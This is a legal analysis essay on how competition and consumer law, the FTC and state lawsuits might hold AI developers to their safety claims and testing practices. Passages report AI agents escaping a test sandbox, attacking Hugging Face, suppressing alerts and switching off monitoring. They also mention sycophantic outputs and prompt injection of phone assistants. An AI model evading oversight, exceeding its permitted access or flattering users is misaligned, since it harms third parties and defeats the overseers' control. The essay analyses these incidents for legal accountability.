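Courts dealt with safety as a defence long before AI. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, made it difficult for customers to use other companies' nails and defended this by arguing that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court rejected the argument. Britain had product-safety laws and officials to enforce them, and Hilti had not asked those officials to act. The judges said it was not a dominant company's task to remove products from the market because it considered them dangerous.

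The Android Auto ruling leaves more room for a security defence. A company may refuse access if admitting a particular app would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use. The DMA has a comparable exception for measures that protect an operating system, but they must be strictly necessary and the gatekeeper must justify them.

American courts have sometimes been more receptive to security arguments. When Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's ban on other app stores on the iPhone, a federal appeals court accepted in 2023 that the ban served security and privacy. Epic lost partly because it had not shown that a less restrictive arrangement would work as well.

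To test a security defence, officials can ask for evidence of the danger, such as incident logs or engineers' assessments from before the restriction. They can also check whether the company applies the same standard to its own product, and whether a narrower measure would have worked, such as vetting applicants, limiting traffic or removing the one app causing the problem.

Meta's defence, which concerned capacity more than security, did badly on these points. Meta told CADE that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's infrastructure. CADE reported that its tribunal found that excluding all third-party AI tools would be disproportionate. The European Commission also rejected the argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta had weakened its case by readmitting the chatbots for a fee. The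 fee could pay for extra servers, but readmitting the chatbots also suggested that the network could handle the extra traffic.

No decision in the WhatsApp cases addresses what would happen if Meta excluded an assistant because it was dangerous, for example because it encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A published standard that Meta applied equally to Meta AI would be far easier to defend than a ban on all competitors. Meta might still face the objection from *Hilti* that public authorities should make such judgments, though this objection is weaker where no authority has the power or knowledge to judge an AI model.

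The same problem could arise for a frontier developer that restricts access to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, partly on security grounds. A company without a dominant position can generally choose its customers, but if one developer came to dominate the market for the most capable models, a rival it turned away might bring a case. The developer would then need evidence that the refusal reduced a real risk.

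### Whether opening platforms makes AI less safe

The danger of forcing a platform to admit a newcomer depends on what the newcomer can access. An assistant on WhatsApp's business service receives the messages people send it but cannot read their other chats. If it gives harmful advice there, it could usually give the same advice through its own app, though WhatsApp may bring it many more users.

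Access to a phone's operating system is riskier. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under the DMA to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features available to Gemini. An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could leak private data or make a payment if it follows hidden instructions on a web page. Gemini is vulnerable to the same attack, so keeping rivals out would not remove the danger. But each additional assistant with deep access gives attackers another target, and Google would have less control over how quickly other companies fixed faults in their assistants.

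Authorities can attach security conditions to access. Under the American search remedy, a competitor that wants Google's data must meet data-security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. These conditions protect the data but do not test how the competitor's model behaves. An authority could in principle require such tests too, but it would have to ensure that the platform owner did not use them to keep competitors out.

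Opening a platform can also help a developer that takes more care than the platform's owner. Without the WhatsApp order, a European parent who wanted a child to use an assistant with better protections on WhatsApp would have had only Meta AI. But the order admits careful and careless developers on the same terms, and many users will keep the assistant that came with the app.

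## Whether developers can be held to their public safety claims

The law on deception covers small developers as well as large ones, because a developer can mislead its customers without market power. Officials can enforce it without deciding how safe a model ought to be, by checking whether the model, or the company's conduct, matched the developer's own description.

### What the FTC must prove

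In a deception case, the FTC has to show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable people and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or how they used it. The claim can be implied. An advertisement that shows a child doing homework with a chatbot implies that the chatbot is suitable for children, and small print saying otherwise usually won't correct that impression. If a company aims its advertising at teenagers, the FTC asks how an ordinary teenager would understand it.

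The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence that its customers did not care about the claim.

The agency also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertised its model as hard to misuse without having tested it would break this rule, even if the claim later turned out to be true.

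Puffery is a boast so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, so it is not legally deceptive. Much of what developers say about safety is close to puffery. In its June 2026 lawsuit, Florida quoted OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A court would struggle to identify what would make that statement false.

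In 2024, a federal judge in New York ruled on a securities case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. He dismissed the claims based on press releases and blog posts that praised the company's security in general terms, but let the government pursue those based on a web page that described specific password and access controls. The government dropped the case in November 2025. Although securities law protects investors, a court could similarly distinguish an AI developer's slogans from its description of a sandbox.

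Promises are harder to challenge than statements of present fact, because a company can make a promise sincerely and later change its plans. In an ordinary fraud case, the plaintiff must show that the company never intended to keep the promise. The FTC need not prove intent, but it still has to identify what was misleading when customers saw the promise. In privacy cases, it has often treated a promise as a claim about the company's current practices. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that was trying to sell customer data it had promised never to share. The FTC could make a similar argument about a safety promise that stayed on a developer's website after staff had stopped following it.

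A developer that publishes nothing about its testing is harder to sue than one that publishes an inaccurate account. In 1984 the FTC ruled on International Harvester, which had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors' tanks and had not warned farmers adequately. The FTC held that this silence was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had told no half-truth that a warning was needed to correct. An unfairness claim, unlike a deception claim, requires proof of substantial injury.

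### The European and British tests

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits both false information and accurate information presented in a way that deceives the average consumer, if the information is likely to change a consumer's decision. The prohibition covers subjects including a product's risks, its test results and the extent of the trader's commitments. Authorities can require the trader to prove a factual claim and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate.

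The directive allows ordinary advertising exaggeration, much as US law allows puffery. But a trader that tells consumers it follows a code of conduct can mislead them by breaking it, provided the commitment is firm and can be checked, not merely an aspiration. A developer's own safety framework may not qualify as a code, because the term seems to refer to rules that several traders agree to follow. The safety commitments that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 would fit that description better.

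Staying silent is riskier for developers in Europe than in the United States. Under the directive, leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision is misleading, and so is giving that information unclearly or too late.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps most of these rules. It covers false information about the product, the trader or anything else relevant to a consumer's decision. The British and EU rules protect people who buy for private purposes, while the FTC also treats small businesses as consumers. This difference matters because many of a developer's customers are companies.

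### One sentence from a safety framework

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, illustrates these difficulties. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability must have safeguards before release that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm." OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose OpenAI rates a new model High for hacking, its testers find that a well-known trick defeats the safeguards, and managers release the model on schedule anyway.

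The FTC would first need to identify a factual claim. The sentence in OpenAI's framework is a rule for future releases, and OpenAI can rewrite it at any time. But once the model is on sale, the framework implies that OpenAI applied the rule to it. If the system card, the technical report published with the model, describes the safeguards as sufficient, that is a statement of present fact, and the FTC would probably rely on it instead.

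The claim must also be misleading. "Sufficiently" is a judgement, which the framework leaves to OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group. The FTC would have a weak case if the testers disagreed and the leaders accepted the more optimistic view in good faith. Its case would be much stronger if the safety group had called the safeguards inadequate or managers had skipped the review, but only internal records could establish either.

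Few people who pay for ChatGPT have read the Preparedness Framework, whose readers are mostly researchers, journalists and officials. OpenAI could therefore also argue that the sentence was not addressed to consumers. The FTC might answer that news reports and sales staff pass such assurances on to them, but it would need examples.

The FTC would rely on its presumption that safety claims are material. OpenAI could reply that someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails does not choose it because it protects strangers' computers. Materiality would be easier to show for business customers, because a company that gives the model access to its own network has more reason to care about such claims. However, European and British consumer law would not protect most of those customers.

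In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its safety framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The group based its accusation on California's frontier AI law, but the same ambiguity would hamper a deception case.

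An advertisement is easier to challenge. Florida also objects to OpenAI's LinkedIn advertising, which told parents that ChatGPT came with "always-on teen safety protections" and extra parental controls, as PPC Land reported. The claim describes the product as it is now, is addressed to buyers, and concerns something they plainly care about. Anyone with a teenager's account can check whether the protections are always on.

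### What the FTC has done about claims for AI

The FTC has mostly brought cases over claims it could measure. In September 2024 it announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed to warn past customers about the service's limits. Three of the other cases were against schemes that promised customers an income from AI-run online shops.

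Several cases in 2024 and 2025 involved safety or accuracy:

- NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, had said that AI filtered out bullying. It agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering the app to under-18s.
- Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that it had exaggerated what they could detect, and that one had missed a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts.
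- Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent tests put the figure at 53% for general text.

In the Evolv case, the FTC challenged a claim about protection from physical danger, which resembles a claim about a frontier model's safeguards. But a tester can check a scanner by carrying a knife through it, and there is no equally simple test of whether a developer has reduced the risk of a catastrophe enough. These companies also settled, so no judge decided how the deception standard applies to claims about AI.

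The fifth case in Operation AI Comply went beyond the company's own statements to what its product let customers do. Rytr's AI writing service included a tool for writing customer reviews and testimonials. The FTC alleged that the tool invented details the user had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced very large numbers of reviews with it. It accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive and of an unfair practice. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. The final order, in December 2024, banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

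A year later the FTC cancelled the order. By then President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC concluded that its complaint had not met the requirements of section 5, and that a tool's potential for misuse was not enough to condemn it.

The reversal leaves intact the rule against a company's own false claims, and the FTC kept bringing such cases under Ferguson. But it makes it harder for the agency to act against a developer on the ground that criminals might use its model. The FTC would have to show that the developer had misled people about its safeguards, or had caused injury that the benefits did not outweigh. The commissioners also cancelled the settlement without going to court, which shows that a settlement gives the public little protection after the agency's leadership changes.

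### Warnings about false answers

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for not warning users clearly and prominently enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The AGCM treated the warning as information users needed before deciding whether to rely on the chatbot.

The AGCM closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments, without fining the company or finding that it had broken the law. DeepSeek promised to give clearer warnings on its website and in its app, in Italian for Italian users, and to train its staff in Italian consumer law. It also described technical work to reduce false answers, though the AGCM accepted that nobody can yet eliminate them. If DeepSeek broke the commitments, it could face a fine of up to €10 million.

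The AGCM took only about seven months to get a practical change from a company based in China. But a warning does not make the model more accurate. It also gives the developer a defence, because users who have read that the chatbot makes things up will find it harder to complain that they were misled.

In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They said such outputs might already break state law. Although the letter could not compel the companies to act, the attorneys general asked them to commit by 16 January 2026 to clearer warnings, independent audits, testing before release and a way to recall a dangerous model.

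The same coalition then subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The states asked how OpenAI keeps users engaged, how it treats children and older people, and what it does about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* traces the last question to April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model endorse harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI withdrew the update after four days and blamed a training signal based on users' approval. That explanation could help the states because it identifies a design choice that made the product less truthful than users had reason to expect.

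### The eight states' lawsuits

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They share outside lawyers, and large parts of the complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying without good grounds that its products were safe, when they were in fact harmful. They object to direct statements and to several other things that they say created a false appearance of safety.

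| What OpenAI conveyed, according to the states | Why they call it misleading | A likely difficulty for the states |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe | It has encouraged suicide and violence and given dangerous medical advice | No reasonable user may take "safe" to mean free of all error |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable | It gives bad advice, for instance on tax | The words are close to puffery, and OpenAI warns of mistakes |
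| The app suits users aged 12 or 13 and over | It exposes children to harm | An age rating is not a promise about every conversation |
| OpenAI would devote more computing power to safety research | It did not keep the pledge | Few customers may have known of the pledge |
| OpenAI is a non-profit | It has largely abandoned that status | OpenAI restructured publicly |

The pledge on computing power is the most specific of these. It appears to be OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Records of computer use could show how much computing power the work received. But the four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI might say it still has time. The states would then have to argue that it had given up the plan while customers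 still believed in it.

The individual suits differ mainly in their emphasis and in the statutes they rely on. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that it had encouraged self-harm, fed delusions and helped people plan violence (Stan 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Its attorney general, Tim Griffin, said OpenAI "knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations". The FTC's standard for deception does not require proof of knowledge, but such proof would make the case more persuasive and might justify a heavier penalty. Arkansas also relies on a children's privacy law and wants the court to halt OpenAI's most advanced testing until outside monitors have checked the safeguards.

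Nebraska's suit challenges the message that ChatGPT is a safe tool and that OpenAI puts safety first. It uses two general consumer laws and a newer law on the design of online services for children (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026). Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict how minors use ChatGPT (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Kansas and West Virginia announced their suits alongside Iowa and Nebraska and make the same central claim about ChatGPT's safety.

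Arizona alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Montana and Arkansas accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data unlawfully. Idaho uses the strongest language, writing of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states also bring a public-nuisance claim, which does not depend on anyone having believed an advertisement.

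The complaints also allege that OpenAI misled users about the risks of talking to a chatbot that imitates human relationships (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). This claim is partly about design. If ChatGPT tells a lonely teenager that it cares, the states can argue that the product itself made the misleading statement and that OpenAI is responsible for it.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The company told Levy that under-18s need a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

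These figures describe typical use, while the states are mostly concerned with a few very serious cases. The point about perfection is a better defence. A carmaker can call a car safe even though people die in it, and the states will have to show that ChatGPT was more dangerous than OpenAI's statements led people to expect. OpenAI may also have to support its claim to be "industry-leading".

The states have a stronger case where OpenAI's own staff had warned of a particular danger and the company kept giving assurances about it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite several whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs. In its later suit, California makes the same argument about OpenAI's assurances about its internal testing, alleging that the company ignored or missed signs of escape (California Attorney General's Office).

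### Whether any court has ruled

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether a frontier developer's safety claims were deceptive. The Florida Attorney General (2026) filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June, and also sued Sam Altman personally. Among other things, Florida wants an order that stops OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Texas has since sued both OpenAI and Altman (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). State courts considering similar facts under different statutes may well reach different answers.

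A May 2025 decision gives some indication of how judges might approach the question. A federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue most of her claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, including one under the state's law on deceptive practices. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, reasoning that a reasonable reader who had seen them would not have taken the output as fact. Consumer-protection law has different rules, but the same reasoning would help a developer accused of misleading consumers by calling its chatbot reliable. It would help less against a claim about teenagers, who may not read a warning or may trust the chatbot anyway.

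States can get results without a court ruling. Levy reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures and an $18 billion settlement of claims from nearly every state. The trial had already begun, which put pressure on Meta to settle. If OpenAI settles too, its products may change without a court deciding what "safe" means.

### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

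The main objection to these cases is that they punish the companies that say the most. If developers can be sued for breaking a promise but usually not for staying silent, careful lawyers will advise them to remove numbers and deadlines from their safety frameworks and to replace "we will" with "we aim to". The public would then know less, and authorities would have less to enforce.

Privacy law offers some evidence for this. In the late 1990s most American companies had no legal duty to publish a privacy policy, and the FTC mainly sued companies that broke their own policies. California made policies compulsory for commercial websites from 2004. In 2021, Ryan Amos and colleagues studied about a million privacy policies and found that the policies had doubled in length over 20 years and become harder to read. Liability was only one possible cause, since new laws also required companies to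 cover more subjects, but compulsory publication did not produce clear promises.

A similar worry is that developers who admit risks can give their opponents material to use against them. CAIDP built its 2023 complaint largely on dangers that OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4, and the eight states cite OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident. Opsahl reported that when Iowa's attorney general announced her suit, she quoted Altman's candid remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits.

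However, competition seems to have done more than the fear of lawsuits to weaken frontier developers' safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance, saying that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. Neither company cited consumer law as a reason.

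OpenAI has also continued to disclose incidents under legal pressure. It disclosed six more in September, after state attorneys general warned that it might have broken the law, and after the October suits it said it would keep sharing details of such cases (Stan). This is weak evidence that legal pressure doesn't stop disclosure, because OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway, and California accuses it of withholding much more. Nobody appears to have compared developers' safety claims before and after the lawsuits.

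Supporters of enforcement reply that some laws now require publication, so a developer can no longer escape liability by saying nothing. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. This answers part of the objection, since a developer must now describe how it deals with catastrophic risks. But it still chooses how demanding its rules are, and it can qualify any of them with "where appropriate". The laws also do not require it to promise anything about everyday harms such as bad medical advice.

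How enforcement affects developers' candour depends partly on which statements authorities challenge. If a developer deletes a slogan after losing a case over it, the public is little worse off. If authorities sue over a detailed commitment that a developer tried to keep, or one that it openly revised before a release, other developers will have good reason to make their frameworks vaguer. A case about a false statement of present fact, such as a claim to have run tests that nobody ran, carries less of this risk because developers can avoid liability by telling the truth.

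## Whether the law reaches how models are built and tested

A developer can test recklessly and still describe its testing truthfully, so an authority that wants safer tests needs a law about conduct as well as one about claims. The main federal option is the ban on unfair practices, but Congress wrote it to protect consumers, and an unreleased model has no consumers. California's suit against OpenAI, which is mostly about what happened inside the laboratory, relies on a broader state statute and on public nuisance law.

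### The federal unfairness test

The FTC can find a practice unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency set out these conditions in a 1980 policy statement. Congress made them law in 1994 to restrain the agency, which had claimed much wider discretion in the 1970s when it tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children. The FTC may cite established public policy as supporting evidence, but not as its main ground for finding a practice unfair.

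If the FTC applied this test to the experiments that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, it could easily show that the victims could not reasonably have avoided the attack, since Hugging Face did not know that anyone was running the experiments. Substantial injury would be harder to show. A small harm to many people can count, but the agency usually looks for lost money or damage to health. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models and datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

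OpenAI could answer that cyber tests benefit everyone, because they reveal what a model can do before criminals get hold of it. But the FTC could limit its objection to running the tests in a weak sandbox. The benefit to weigh would then be the money and time OpenAI saved by not building a better sandbox.

### What the data-security cases established

The FTC has used the unfairness test against poor data security since 2005, and the leading case is against the hotel group Wyndham. Hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009, stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. According to the FTC, Wyndham had stored card details in readable text and allowed passwords that were easy to guess.

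In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that a company can be responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even if someone else inflicts it. The court rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it. Wyndham also complained that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. The judges replied that the statute requires weighing costs and benefits, including how likely and how large the harm is and what stronger security would cost. After the second break-in, at the latest, Wyndham had reason to suspect that it would fail this test.

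That reasoning applies quite well to a sandbox that fails to contain AI agents. A developer whose agents have already escaped several times is in much the same position as a hotel group after its second break-in, and is easier to blame because its own software carried out the attack. But Wyndham's victims were guests who had given it their card numbers. The court was also deciding only whether the case could continue, and Wyndham settled a few months later.

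*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) shows that the FTC can lose even when a court accepts much of its argument. A billing manager at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonable" security programme. The appeals court assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair, but refused to enforce the order because it did not say what LabMD had to do.

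The judges considered what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying its order. The agency's expert would testify that a reasonable programme included a particular measure, and LabMD's would disagree. The judge hearing that case would then have to invent the requirement while punishing the company for breaking it. The FTC has since written more detailed security orders that specify measures such as encryption, access controls and staff training.

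An order to test models "safely" would have the same defect. A court could more easily enforce an order to keep test computers physically disconnected from the internet, or to have someone on duty who can shut down every agent. Officials can write such an order only if they know which measures work, and measures that contain today's models may fail with next year's.

### California's case against OpenAI

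Rob Bonta filed California's suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. At a press conference that day, Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

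The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new security holes and carry out attacks by themselves, and that they behaved unpredictably. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but the state says it deliberately omitted or removed them during experiments and training. OpenAI then ran the models in an environment that the state calls "flawed and exploitable".

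The allegations about monitoring may be more damaging. The state says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It also describes an attack in which swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

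Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state. The gap supports the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of loss of control. An agent that reaches a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a hospital database could both count.

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and wants the defendants to surrender any profits from the violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that OpenAI would have to restore money that people and organisations lost.

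OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Smalley reported that the company told CNBC it had taken several steps since the attack: publishing a technical report and a separate independent report, notifying the affected organisations, and strengthening the safeguards on its research systems. These steps could help OpenAI in court, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made, but they do not address the allegation that it missed the earlier warnings.

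The case has barely begun, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. Bonta repeated the accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI can start with a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a case because the alleged facts, even if true, break no law. If the suit survives, a judge will probably decide it without a jury, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that the parties have no right to one under the Unfair Competition Law.

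### Why California's law may go further

The Unfair Competition Law lets the state challenge a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice is unlawful, the state can rely on a breach of almost any other law. California's computer-crime statute may be hard to use this way, because it punishes people who knowingly access a system without permission, and OpenAI says it didn't know. A proven public nuisance would be easier to use, because creating one is itself unlawful in California.

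A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general does not have to show that anybody relied on the deception or lost money.

The meaning of "unfair" is less settled. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and others ask whether it goes against a policy in a particular law. A few have borrowed the federal test. If the judge in OpenAI's case does the same, California will lose much of its advantage on unfairness claims.

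Public nuisance law can apply even where nothing is bought or sold. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, as something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable.

| | FTC unfairness | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance in California |
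|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be at risk? | Consumers | Depends on the ground; a breach of another law can be enough | A community or a considerable number of people |
| Must harm have happened already? | No, but it must be likely | No, for the attorney general | No, but the judge will want strong evidence of a threat |
| Who can sue? | The FTC | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Public officials, and private parties with a special injury |

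The best-known modern precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses. They had promoted the paint for indoor use decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The ruling depended on that knowledge, which may be why California stresses that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them. This objection is much weaker in a case about internal testing, because OpenAI owned the models and was running them itself. The lack of buyers is a serious problem for a consumer-law claim, but it brings the case closer to a traditional nuisance such as factory pollution.

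### OpenAI's likely defences

OpenAI can point out that Hugging Face was not its customer. This objection would matter most in an FTC case, but it would not necessarily defeat one. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness case against a website that let users create cheques but did not properly verify that the bank accounts were theirs. Many of the victims had never used the site, but they were ordinary consumers, whereas Hugging Face is a company. The FTC would therefore do better to build its case on the people whose datasets the agents accessed.

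In California, the same objection raises the question of what counts as a public right. OpenAI could argue that an intrusion into one company's servers is a private wrong, for which Hugging Face can sue. The state answers that the danger extends to almost any service that uses a computer or the internet. It cites attacks on public information websites and on foreign government databases that hold health information. Barmann reported that it also fears for "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions". The judge may give these predictions less weight than the attacks that have occurred.

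Causation is fairly simple for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI accepts that its models carried it out. OpenAI could still dispute its share of the blame, since the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security hole. The state would have to link the damage to something OpenAI should have done differently, for example by showing that a working alarm would have stopped the agents on the first day. The state would find it much harder to show that the same failings will lead to a blackout. OpenAI has changed its safeguards since July, so the state would need evidence about OpenAI's current systems.

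No settled standard defines how secure a sandbox must be. The state relies partly on OpenAI's internal policies, which it says the company broke. These policies are useful evidence because OpenAI can hardly call its own rules impractical. But holding companies to their internal policies could lead them to write weaker ones, which is also a risk with public promises.

OpenAI's remark that every major lab has the same problem may be the start of a defence based on industry custom. Other developers also test models without the usual safeguards, so leaving them out is not obviously careless if the containment is good. But American courts do not accept custom as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the weather forecast. Most tugs had no such radios, but the court still found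 the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The state could try to avoid a dispute over whether the developer was careful enough by arguing that these tests are abnormally dangerous. Courts treat blasting with explosives this way, and make the company pay for the damage however careful it was. No court appears to have treated AI testing as abnormally dangerous.

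Federal preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, is a weak defence for now because Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. A comprehensive bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support was still pending in mid-November, according to Barmann. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute.

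A future federal law could change this, depending on its wording. Congress often preserves general state laws when it overrides specific ones, and the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance are general laws far older than AI. OpenAI could reply that a court order on how to build a sandbox regulates AI, whatever law it is based on. It could also object that the 50 states might each impose a different testing standard on the same laboratory.

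### Requests to stop development altogether

Four non-profit groups want a court to stop the development of new frontier models, whereas California is asking only that OpenAI develop its models more safely. On 12 November the groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and any development of superintelligence.

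Since 2004, private groups, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups suing AI companies say they had to divert resources from other planned work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to Aetna's policy, so the requirement may be easier to meet than it appears.

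The groups will find it harder to justify the order they want. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the developers' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That is a guess about the whole technology over many years, so a judge cannot work out from it how much danger comes from Google's next model, or how much a freeze on five companies would reduce the danger if developers elsewhere carried on.

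Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI is about ChatGPT, a product already on sale, and has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In September the state also sought to restrict future models, filing a motion for an order that would let OpenAI develop them only under independent supervision. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards, Bot Mutiny reported, citing Reuters. The timing suggests that the motion may have contributed to the pause, but the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI reason to stop.

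### A small chance of an enormous loss

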